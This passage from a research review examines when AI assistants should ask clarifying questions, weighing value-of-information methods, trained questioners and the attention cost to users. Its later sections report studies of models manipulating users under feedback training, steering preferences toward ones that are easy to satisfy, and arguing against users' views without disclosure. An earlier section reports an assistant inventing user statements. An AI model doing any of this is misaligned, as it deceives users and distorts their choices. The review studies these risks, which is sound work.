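In 20 Questions, by contrast, a poor question eliminates few candidates, and the answers together have to single out one name. Choosing questions carefully therefore probably helps little when preferences are closely related and a rough profile will do, and more when the assistant needs an exact fact and has many possibilities to rule out.

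### Asking or acting

All these tests set the number of questions, or at least the maximum, in advance. Dong and colleagues instead let their assistant stop as soon as no question was worth its price. They tested it on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user had in mind, with a reward of 1
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, with a reward of 10
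- predicting which of three flights a user would choose, given five earlier choices
- buying a product after the researchers had removed details such as colour and size from the request

The alternatives were to ask nothing, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model decide when to stop asking, or to ask until its stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tried several fixed numbers and thresholds and compared their method with whichever setting did best for each task and penalty per question. The value-of-information method had no setting to adjust, yet it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

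It performed poorly when the penalty for each question was high. The next table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and disease tasks combined. The scores are the rewards minus the penalties for questions.

| Price per question | Value of information | Best alternative | What the best alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
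| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asked nothing |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the assistant would have done better to ask no questions. A correct calculation would have led it to do that, so it must have overestimated the value of the answers. Methods that pick the highest of several rough estimates tend to make this error. The model's probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, and the diseases carried ten times the reward.

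In this experiment the assistant chose from prepared questions and knew the reward for each correct answer, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would write its own questions or judge the stakes of a real request. Each question also carried the same penalty, however long or difficult it was.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method, REVOIR, on ambiguous questions. For example, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. The simulated user had one intended reading, and a language model scored the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the test, the assistant could answer only once, while in the other, the user could reject an answer and clarify the intended reading.

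To isolate the effect of the objective, the researchers also built an otherwise identical version of REVOIR that maximised information gain. A third method used the same list of goals but asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini, these two methods gave answers of about the same quality as REVOIR's when the first answer was final. But they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions, so much of the information they gathered evidently made no difference to the answer.

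The results for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, come from tests in which users could correct mistakes. For the first two methods, the table gives results under the tightest message-length limits the researchers tried.

| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| Maximise information | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
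| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Let the model reason and decide | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when corrections were allowed, while every other method asked more. This agrees with the earlier calculation that an assistant should often act before asking if mistakes are easy to correct. However, the simulated user made corrections unusually easy because it compared every answer with the intended meaning. A person who doesn't know there was a remake might accept the wrong actor's name.

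The differences in answer quality are small. Direct answers with no questions scored 0.495, and a model that saw the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619. When the first answer was final, letting Llama-3.1-8B reason and decide for itself whether to ask scored 0.541, nearly the same as REVOIR's 0.544, with a similar number of questions. This simpler method processed about 2,600 tokens, or pieces of text, per conversation, compared with about 16,800 for REVOIR. REVOIR's clearest advantage on this model was that it asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers.

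Giving a model more time to reason did not make it better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort without REVOIR's calculation. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little or not at all. Other recent models followed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to improve their answers to the question as written rather than to consider whether the user might have meant something else.

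An assistant can also handle an ambiguous question by answering every reading of it. When asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors in four versions. Its direct answers scored higher than those of every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. For a short factual question, such an answer may well suit the user better than a clarifying question. Answering every reading would not work for a hotel booking, because the assistant can't carry out all of them.

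REVOIR's largest gains came in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant carried out tasks such as making an omelette. Each user had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences. A model fine-tuned on examples of the task to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that asked at every opportunity used even more questions and satisfied about 6 percentage points fewer preferences than REVOIR.

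About half of REVOIR's advantage over the fine-tuned model came from information about other users. It satisfied 56% to 59% when it had their profiles as examples and about 50% without them. As with CAPE, knowing what people tend to want helped at least as much as a good rule for asking questions.

REVOIR may also have stopped asking questions too early in the kitchen test. Its designers set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. Yet it stopped asking and went on to miss more than 40% of preferences. Some of the misses may reflect bad planning in the kitchen. Others may involve preferences that the assistant never asked about because they weren't on its list of possible goals.

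### Training a model to ask

REVOIR and BED-LLM make many calls to a language model before each question. Training could teach a model to ask good questions without that delay. STaR-GATE, an early method from 2024, had a model hold practice conversations, kept those that ended in good answers and trained the model on them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, point out that this approach credits the conversation as a whole and doesn't show which question helped.

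Without such a signal, a model can fail to adapt its questions to the user. The reinforcement-learning model in Bose and colleagues' comparison was rewarded only through the judge's score for the final response. For one medical problem, it began with the same three questions for all eight users whose conversations the researchers examined, although their preferences had nothing in common. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions in the same order. Typically, four of its five questions concerned features on which the user had no strong preference, and it did not adjust in response.

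Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the one for a correct final answer. The first scores each question by how much the user's reply helps. A copy of the model that stays unchanged during training estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply. The reward is 0.3 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, within set limits. For example, if the reply raises the probability from 30% to 90%, the difference is 1.10 and the reward is 0.33.

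The second reward depends on whether the model asks questions when it should. If the request is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking at least one question and loses 0.3 for asking none. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gains nothing extra for answering directly. These rewards require training data labeled with the correct answer and whether the request is ambiguous.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the simulated user. Their main dataset contains about 15,000 training questions about company accounts, 16% of them ambiguous. One is about the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Before training, the model asked for "more context", got no new information and gave a wrong total. After training, it asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

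The next table covers the larger model. The answer score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to decide for itself | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for helpful replies | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
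| CIGAsk without the reward for the decision to ask | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| CIGAsk without either | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |

The model seldom asked questions when trained without the reward for the decision to ask. When trained without the reward for helpful replies, it still asked, but its answers after a question were less accurate. An unchanged copy of the model judged the replies. When the model in training judged its own questions instead, the answer score fell to 0.607.

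CIGAsk asked about 26% of clear requests, and most requests in the dataset are clear. Out of every 100 requests, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of the users it questioned would have had nothing to clarify. The same training gave a much better balance when applied to a different model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774.

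The result also depended on the size of the reward for deciding to ask. The answer score dropped to about 0.70 when this reward was 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. However, the method also worked on two other datasets after retraining, and the trained model asked for clarification on fewer than 10% of ordinary trivia and search questions that it had not seen in training.

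CIGAsk teaches a model whether to ask but gives it little reason to stop. The reward for asking is the same whether the model asks one question or the maximum of three, and on the main dataset an extra question carries no penalty. The reward that Pranav M R and colleagues used for their photograph task had a related gap, and their assistants stopped too soon. Neither reward includes the burden on the user, so a model can't learn from it to weigh that burden against the value of another answer.

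Other methods from 2026 use different rewards. InfoPO, by Li and colleagues, rewards a question when the user's reply changes what the assistant is likely to do next. This is close to value of information, since a question gets no reward if the reply changes nothing, but a change is not always an improvement. AskBench scores each conversation against a written checklist, which someone has to prepare for every training example.

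### How the simulated user affects the result

These results depend on how much the simulated user reveals. Simulators tend to volunteer more than people do, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues found, so the designers of these tests limited what theirs would say. Bose and colleagues' simulated users gave only a rating or said they had no strong preference. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulator answered in one sentence and called a question irrelevant if the intended meaning did not answer it. Li and colleagues told theirs to keep replies under 20 words, reveal one fact at a time and ask the assistant to be more specific when a question was vague.

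Such rules stop an assistant from succeeding with a vague question such as "can you tell me more?", but they may also make open questions look less useful than they are. A real user who is asked for more context about a company's losses might well mention the year. Training with a simulator that never does so will favour narrow questions, and part of CIGAsk's apparent skill may come from fitting its simulator's rules.

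Bose and colleagues trained another version of their reinforcement-learning model with simulated users who added a sentence or two to each answer. These longer answers led to the invented user statements mentioned earlier. In one conversation, the user was an instrument maker from Kraków who wanted medical symptoms grouped into patterns and wanted time to take in each point. The assistant began its first question with "You mentioned" and attributed to him a preference he had never expressed. It did the same in the next four questions, one of which credited him with knowing about complications from blood transfusions.

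The simulated user never objected to the assistant's invented statements. It said it had no strong preference or told the assistant to use its own judgment. Four of its five answers contained no useful information, and the assistant learned neither of the user's real preferences. A person would probably have pointed out the mistake, but nothing in training discouraged the assistant from inventing statements. This could do more harm with real users, because some might go along with a preference they never had.

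An unreliable simulator can also harm training. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with two smaller models in turn. CIGAsk's answer score fell only from 0.795 to 0.783 with a 7-billion-parameter simulator, but to 0.677 with a 3-billion-parameter one. In eight ambiguous cases that the researchers checked by hand, the larger simulator's reply matched the user's intended meaning every time, while the smaller one's matched only once. For example, when asked which expense it meant, the smaller simulator named research and development, although the hidden goal concerned selling and administrative costs. The assistant then received a misleading reply and a lower reward even though it had asked a good question.

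Few of these studies compared their simulators with people. Bose and colleagues relied on an earlier human evaluation of PrefDisco's simulated users, list of preferences and judge. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had annotators read finished conversations, imagine that they had asked the original question and decide whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The annotators agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases.

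Agreement was much higher for answers the simulator had accepted (64 of 71) than for those it had rejected (8 of 18). In six of the disputed rejections, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. People might have missed those mistakes or let them pass, so real users would probably correct an assistant less often than the simulator did. This weakens the case for having an assistant act first and rely on users' corrections.

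The same study compared the automatic scores with people's preferences between two answers. Annotators considered the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, their preference matched the automatic score 41 times. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods may therefore be too small for a user to notice. This check covered only the finished answers, not whether people would have replied to the clarifying questions as the simulator had.

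Researchers can also make a simulator less cooperative. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had theirs dismiss a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still gave the best answers when the first answer was final. In further tests with Llama-3.1-8B, they gradually raised the share of dismissive replies to 90%. REVOIR and its information-maximising version held up, while the answers of models that reasoned and decided for themselves became noticeably worse.

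Even this inattentive user replied to every message. None of the simulated users became annoyed, gave up halfway or went to another assistant, and none changed its mind because of a question. In experiments that penalized questions, the researchers chose the size of the penalty. A method that asks a fifth as many questions as another would surely save people some effort, but these tests can't show how much, or how many questions people will put up with.

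## What questions cost the user

An assistant can weigh a question's benefit against its burden on the user only if it can quantify that burden. Studies with people measure it in several ways, which often give conflicting results.

### Counts, minutes and ratings

Questions are easy to count and limit, but a count gives a quick yes/no question the same weight as a request for someone's medical history. The total also depends on what counts as one question. In the customer-service tests in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), the average message that asked the user for something contained about two separate questions. Counting words would reflect the extra questions in such messages, and timing the answers should identify hard questions as well as long ones.

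But time can also be misleading. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave 89 people web-search tasks and showed most of them clarifying questions written to be good, middling or poor. Someone researching the city of Bellevue, Washington, might be asked "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" or be asked about a hospital of that name in New York.

| Questions shown | Average session | Satisfaction | Rated the help positively | Negatively |
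|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 seconds | 3.33 | 25% | 50% |
| Only poor ones | 69 seconds | 3.00 | 22% | 70% |
| Only good ones | 90 seconds | 3.65 | 72% | 12% |
| One with every search, some of them good | 109 seconds | 3.32 | 62% | 28% |

Users were more satisfied in sessions with good questions than in sessions with no questions, even though good questions added 23 seconds to the average session. They were less satisfied in sessions with poor questions, which added only two seconds. The groups were small and the ratings varied widely, so differences of 0.3 could be due to chance. A good question after a poor one did not fully restore satisfaction, which averaged 3.04 in those sessions, still lower than in sessions with no questions.

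An earlier study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), also found that poor questions harmed people's searches. It concluded that asking nothing may be better than asking poor or middling questions. In the later study, though, people who saw only middling questions rated their satisfaction 3.63.

Research on interruptions gives another reason to distrust time as a measure of the burden on users. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke found that people finished an office task faster when interrupted, and just as well, but reported more stress, frustration and effort.

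Timing also matters because questions can interrupt the user. Eric Horvitz argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) that software should consider where the user's attention is before offering help, and should take into account the disruption of bothering someone needlessly. A question asked seconds after a request reaches a user who is still thinking about it. The same question could be much more disruptive after an agent has worked alone for an hour, because the user may be busy with something else.

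Researchers can also ask people how much effort the questions took. Zheng and colleagues gave participants two clarifying questions at a time, each with two options. Participants rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10, and only 17% agreed that answering them was an extra effort. Afterwards, they asked for changes based on personal taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% without questions. Answering two easy questions may therefore have saved them some work correcting the answer. But the participants were paid and had to answer before they could continue, so their ratings are weak evidence of when a user would give up.

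### How many questions people will answer

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) let people stop answering questions whenever they liked. Each participant read a description of a product from Amazon, then tried to find it by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to questions such as whether a certain feature was relevant. The system picked the question that split the remaining probability most evenly, and after each answer it showed pictures of the 16 most likely products.

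One group used a system that silently corrected any wrong answer. The other group's system used people's actual answers, 12% of which contradicted the product description.

| | Corrected answers | People's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
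| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

People answered almost twice as many questions with the system they liked less. A high count may mean that the questions aren't working. The median of 7 also doesn't show how many questions the first group would have tolerated, because most of them stopped when they had what they wanted. Any measure based on when users leave has the same problem, since users may leave satisfied or annoyed.

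Asking people directly for their limit has a weakness too, since in two tests the limit they stated was close to the number of questions they had just answered. About half of the first group said they would answer six to ten questions. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) reports a similar test with 21 people, who answered a median of 12 questions per product; 71% said they would answer between 10 and 20.

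These figures are probably optimistic for an AI assistant. The researchers paid the participants and gave them a specific product to find, and a typical answer took about five seconds. Someone who has to check a calendar or choose between two hotels will need longer. Participants also varied widely. In the group with corrected answers, the number of questions answered for a product ranged from 2 to 48.

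In long surveys, people may keep answering but take less care. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) found in a web survey that people answered later questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly. In the product searches, by contrast, the share of wrong answers stayed about the same throughout. But these searches were much shorter than most surveys, and anyone who grew tired could leave, so the later answers came from the people most willing to continue.

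### A cost that depends on the question

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on counting by charging more for some questions than for others. Each message that asks for something costs one unit, with surcharges if it is hard to read or not worth asking:

attention cost = 1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

A language model scores readability from 0 to 20 and value from 0 to 10. A readable message is short, makes clear what the agent needs and why, and asks one thing that the user can answer easily. A question has high value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. The model scores each question without seeing the reply.

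A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. If a travel assistant asks for an arrival date that the user has already given, the question might be equally readable but have a value of only 2, so it would cost 1 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 units. Two questions like that cost 4.0 units, nearly as much as three of the first kind, which cost 4.2.

The researchers tested whether the formula matches what people find tiring by having two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations between an agent and a simulated user. In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions, so counting questions could not separate them. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. The researchers then checked how well each part of the formula alone predicted the judgments on the same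 pairs.

| Score used to pick the more tiring conversation | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Full attention cost | 75.0% |
| Low question value alone | 73.6% |
| Reading effort alone | 57.3% |
| Number of words in the questions | 56.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so almost all of the formula's success came from penalising avoidable questions. Hard or long questions may still burden users, but the study was poorly suited to detecting either effect because the paired conversations were of similar length and differed little in reading effort. The researchers had also chosen pairs that clearly differed in how much attention they required, which makes agreement easier.

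In the other 60 pairs, one agent could ask a single question and the other could ask any number. The annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring in only 62.5% of judgments. All of these judgments came from two people reading conversations they had not taken part in. The study did not measure how tired anyone became while answering.

### What a cap saves and what it loses

Zhang and colleagues then tested eight language models with limits of one, two and three questions. The tasks came from retail, airline and telecom support and from online shopping. The simulated users gave details only when asked. Once an agent reached its limit, it had to continue with the information it had and use reasonable defaults. Reward is the average task score out of 100.

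| Questions allowed | Attention cost | Cost saved | Reward | Share of total reward kept | Share of asking's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 1.2 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 2.1 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 2.8 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 4.4 | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

An agent limited to one question keeps 86% of the reward it would earn without the limit, but an agent that asks nothing keeps 72%, so the limit gives up about half the benefit of asking. The share of total reward measures how much worse the service becomes overall, while the share of the benefit measures how much of the possible gain from answering questions the user loses. Reporting only the share of total reward would make almost any limit look good, including a limit of zero questions.

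Questions that unlimited agents asked beyond a three-question limit added 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention cost, about half the average for all questions. The effect of limiting questions varied by task. In shopping, where one message often asked for several requirements, a limit of one kept 93% of the benefit. In the three kinds of customer support, it kept only 20% to 35%. On research tasks, limits of one to eight questions produced an average saving of only 16%, with a loss of 3.1 points.

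The formula does not count steps that company policy requires, such as identity checks and mandatory confirmations, even though the user has to respond to them. These steps averaged more than three per conversation. If each one also counted as one unit, the savings from the three limits would fall to 38%, 27% and 17%.

Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%. Models differed greatly in how much they gained by asking. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over asking nothing, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Setting the same question limit for every model would therefore block some useful questions and still allow many poor ones.

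Attention cost counts only the questions an agent asks, so an agent can score well by failing to ask about something important. Each shopping task withheld an average of 7.1 requirements, such as a size or a maximum price. Agents with no question limit learned only 31% of them, or about two per task. They asked an average of 1.3 questions, even though the simulated shopper would have answered more. With a limit of three questions, agents learned 30%. In these tasks, agents missed requirements far more because they failed to ask than because of the limit.

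### Why one value-of-information gate failed

Zhang and colleagues found that screening clarifying questions by their value raised attention cost by 4% and lowered reward by 2 points, compared with no screening. They adapted the value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues, which had done well in its own tests, to decide whether each question should be asked. In principle, such a method should do better than a limit on the number of questions, which ignores what each one is worth.

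The agent follows the usual method, with up to five interpretations of what the user needs and up to four questions. The gate then calculates how much the best question would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, on average. If the increase is more than 0.27, the agent asks that question.

A full value-of-information calculation compares how well the agent's actions would turn out with and without the answer. The gate's shortcut gives the same result only if the right interpretation is worth 1 and every wrong one is worth 0. In the hotel example, the likeliest goal has a probability of 40%. Asking whether the trip is for work or holiday raises that to 80%, so the gate would approve the question even though the answer can't change the booking. Asking about step-free access raises it to only 50%, so the gate would reject the only question whose answer could change the booking.

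The gate was also lenient. It did not check confirmations or suggestions, and in customer support the agent could still send a question after the gate had rejected two revisions. In a sample of reviews, 82% of the best questions passed the threshold. Stricter enforcement, with a threshold of 0.50 and no exceptions, reduced the number of questions three GPT models asked from 3.4 to 1.7, but they still earned 4.2 points less than agents with a simple limit at the same attention cost.

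When the researchers combined the original threshold with a limit of one to three questions, the gate selected less valuable questions than the agents chose without it. Among the questions it approved, its estimates did not correlate with the value scores. These results are evidence against this shortcut and the probabilities it uses. The experiment did not test a calculation that includes the consequences of a mistake.

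### Ways to lower the cost

An assistant loses the least by cutting questions the user has already answered. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that checks each drafted question against a memory of the conversation, a method they call memory-guided review. The memory holds the user's replies word for word and a separate summary of what the agent has found with its tools. The same model is then called a second time to approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it.

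With the same limits on the number of questions, the review lowered attention cost by a further 13% but also lowered reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with low value scores and only 5% of those with high scores. Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions at similar rates. In telecom tasks with GPT-6-Astra, 36% of the questions about the user's phone line were repeats when the reviewer had no memory. Showing the reviewer more of the recent conversation halved that figure, and giving it a permanent record of the user's replies cut it to 1%. The review saves the user some effort but adds about eight seconds of waiting per conversation.

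An agent can also save questions by looking things up, but it can mistake a fact for a preference. In the shopping tasks, the reviewer often blocked questions about size or colour because the product page listed the available options. Nearly 95% of the draft questions it blocked asked about something the shopper had not yet revealed. A new rule required the reviewer to justify each block by citing an earlier answer, a tool that could supply the answer, or a reason why no answer would change what the agent did. Reward on those tasks rose from 40.0 to 45.2 for three models. The same rule appeared to lower reward on the retail support tasks used for development, so the researchers did not apply it there.

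The benefit of the review also depended on how forthcoming the simulated users were. With a limit of one question, the review raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked for. Under the original instructions for the simulated users, it lowered reward by 2.5 points.

Clickable options can make a question quicker to answer, as long as the list is short. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), a study of search logs, questions with more than two options had similar click rates however many they offered. Click rates measure whether people responded, not how much effort choosing took. *RecalibrateGPT* (Wani, 2026) compared ordinary chat with an interface that let people narrow or redirect an answer with one click. Twelve participants rated the workload of the one-click interface at 2.7 out of 7, compared with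 5.4 for ordinary chat. They were comparing prepared screens, and the buttons did not answer clarifying questions, so the result only hints that less typing would help.

An assistant can also state a default and let the user correct it, as in "I'll book a standard room unless you need step-free access." In a related study, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (*Let Me Clarify*, 2026) tested two tools on 32 people who were defining what they look for in an essay. One tool asked questions until a description seemed specific enough to turn into a computable measure. The other proposed measures at every step, which participants could accept, reject or refine.

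Participants rated the workload almost the same for both tools, at 43.3 out of 100 for the one that asked first and 43.1 for the one that proposed something for them to correct. Twelve people preferred the tool that asked and 16 preferred the one that proposed, but 20 of the 28 chose whichever they had used last. Proposing was therefore not clearly easier on users than asking. It also takes effort to read a proposal and work out what is wrong with it.

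### Whose estimate should count

When users differ, no single cost can be right for all of them. In the essay study, one participant said that a question had helped them discover what they valued in a story. Another complained that the tool had got stuck on a distinction that did not interest them. A language model might have scored both questions the same in advance.

Zhang and colleagues let the trade-off depend on how much reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. Based on the averages in the table of question limits, no limit is best for a user who would give up less than about 1.7 points. A limit of two questions is best between 1.7 and 3.3 points, and a limit of one is best between 3.3 and 5.8. Above 5.8, the agent should ask nothing. These thresholds would shift with the model, because an agent that asks better questions should have a higher limit.

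Developers could assign the same value to every user's time, but their interests differ from the user's. A company may want fewer questions because each uses computing time, or more because the answers are useful for marketing. The company also decides which identity checks and confirmations to require, and the formula does not count those. The user spends the time and is usually best placed to judge what it is worth.

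Users are less able to judge how useful a question would be before they see it. For example, someone who asks for no questions may not know that a hotel has stairs at the entrance. The user could reasonably decide how much attention to give to questions, perhaps by choosing between a quick and a thorough mode, while the assistant estimates what each answer would change. The assistant could then ask more or less readily as it learns how that person responds, though a short reply might mean either that the user is impatient or that the question was easy. A user's impatience is also a weak reason to skip a question whose answer protects somebody else, such as a travelling companion who uses a wheelchair.

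## Experiments on whether questions change people's goals and judgement

Weighing a question's benefit against its burden makes sense only if the user's goal stays the same during the questioning, but questions can change what users say or want, even when nobody intends it. They can also change how carefully users check the answer that follows.

### How a question can steer

Suppose the assistant booking the hotel in Lisbon asks whether the user would rather stay near the nightlife or near the museums. The question makes location seem important, perhaps more important than the user had thought. It also offers only two answers, so a user who mainly wants a quiet room can't say so. If an earlier question had mentioned noise, the same user might have chosen the museums, expecting a quieter street.

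The assistant's belief can also lead it to steer unusual users towards what the majority wants. Suppose only 2% of users need step-free access, and 10% of people answer a question about it wrongly, whether they need it or not. Out of every 1,000 users, 18 who need access say yes, and so do 98 who don't. A yes raises the probability of needing access to only about 16%. The accessible hotel becomes the better choice at 30%, so the assistant books the standard one for someone who has just said they need access. The calculation is correct for the average user, but people with the rare need have to insist, and some may give up and accept what suits the majority. Errors can also affect the majority, as when VISTA became less accurate for people who held the majority view.

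| Possible route | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| A question makes its topic seem important | Surveys and health studies |
| The options limit the answer | Surveys |
| Wording or order shifts the answer | Surveys, and feedback for training AI |
| A question treats something false as true | Witness interviews, some by chatbots |
| The assistant's belief favours typical users | Replays of recorded answers, which measure only accuracy |
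| The assistant gains from users who are easy to satisfy | Training experiments with language models |
| Answering questions makes the user check the result less | An experiment with an assistant's clarifying questions |

Only the experiment on checking used an assistant's clarifying questions, so the evidence on the other routes is indirect.

### Rewards for users who are easy to satisfy

Steering becomes more likely if developers train an assistant on users' satisfaction, because the assistant can raise satisfaction either by meeting people's wishes or by encouraging wishes that are easier to meet. Suppose it scores 9 with easy-going users and 6 with particular ones, and 45% of users are easy-going. Its expected score is 7.35. If a few questions about the trouble that special requests cause made one in five particular users easy-going, the expected score would rise to 7.68, even though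 the hotels would be no better.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines this incentive formally. A system has an incentive to influence the user towards a set of preferences if the user would most likely end up with those preferences under the system's best strategy, but with different ones without its influence. The incentive exists in the example because the user has a 56% chance of ending up easy-going if the assistant asks its questions, and a 55% chance of staying particular if it doesn't.

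*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows in experiments that training language models to win good feedback from users can produce manipulation, even with a simple combination of established methods. The paper also notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Neither finding shows that such training would distort clarifying questions.

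Most of the simulated users described earlier had a hidden goal that could not change. An assistant trained on them therefore gains nothing by trying to steer users toward a different goal, but the experiments also could not have detected such steering.

A model may also have leanings that nobody chose to reward. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models pick a side on 220 contested questions, then had a simulated user lean one way and ask for help thinking it through. When the user leaned against the model's side, the reply one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time, compared with 16% when the two agreed. In 85% of the replies that argued against the user, the model did not say that it had a view. A model with such a leaning might also choose questions or options that favour its side, but this study tested only advice.

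### What surveys show about options, wording and order

Surveys provide the best evidence on how questions affect answers, because researchers can give different versions of a question to random parts of a large sample. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election about which issue had mattered most to voters. When voters chose from a list of five issues, 58% picked the economy. When they answered in their own words, only 35% mentioned it. Only 8% of those given the list named an issue outside it, compared with 43% of those who weren't, so the list must have changed the answers of at least 35% of people.

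It is hard to say which version of the question better captured what mattered to voters. Some voters may have overlooked the economy until they saw it on the list, while others may have picked it because their own issue was missing. An assistant's list of options could likewise remind a traveller of a real need or lead them to leave one out.

The label on an option also affects how many people choose it. In a 2002 poll, 34% said that foreign policy was the more important focus for the president and 52% chose domestic policy. When "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy", 52% chose it and 33% chose domestic policy.

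Changing a question's wording can have similar effects. In 2005, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but 44% favoured letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide". In 2003, support for military action in Iraq was 68%, but it was 43% when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. That wording added a relevant consideration, so part of the difference may reflect better-informed thinking.

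Earlier questions can also influence later answers. In 2008, 81% of people said that Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama if they had just answered a similar question about Democratic leaders working with Republicans. Without that earlier question, the share was 66%. People seem to feel that they should ask the same of both sides.

The order of the options usually matters less. Across 21 of its surveys, Pew Research Center (2019) found an average effect of 3 percentage points on questions that let people select several options. It also describes a case with an effect of 15 points.

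Some of these effects do not appear in every country. Stark, Silber and colleagues, in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, retested two question-order effects on 25,640 people in 12 countries. Both appeared wherever the conditions the researchers considered necessary were met, and respondents' education made no difference. A wording effect was less general. In the United States in 1981, adding the word "freedom" to a question had increased approval of allowing speeches against religion. The University of Mannheim's *Lack of Replication or Generalization?* summarises new experiments with 23,370 people, in which the effect appeared again in the US and in four of ten other countries.

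Being asked a question can slightly change what people later do. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests in which people said whether they intended or expected to do something. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 60%. The effect was larger for behaviour that was easy or socially desirable. A later review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found much smaller effects of 0.14 standard deviations for students and 0.05 for everyone else. An effect of 0.05 would raise the share from 50% to about 52%. An assistant that asks about travel insurance might therefore sell slightly more of it, but probably not enough to matter in most conversations.

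Polls ask about public issues to which many respondents have given little thought. But a traveller usually knows the dates of a trip however the question is worded, so questions should steer users less on facts like these than on tastes and trade-offs. Adaptive questioning also gives each user a different sequence of questions, so two people with the same goal could give different first answers by chance, then get different follow-up questions that push their later answers further apart.

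### A wording experiment in feedback for AI

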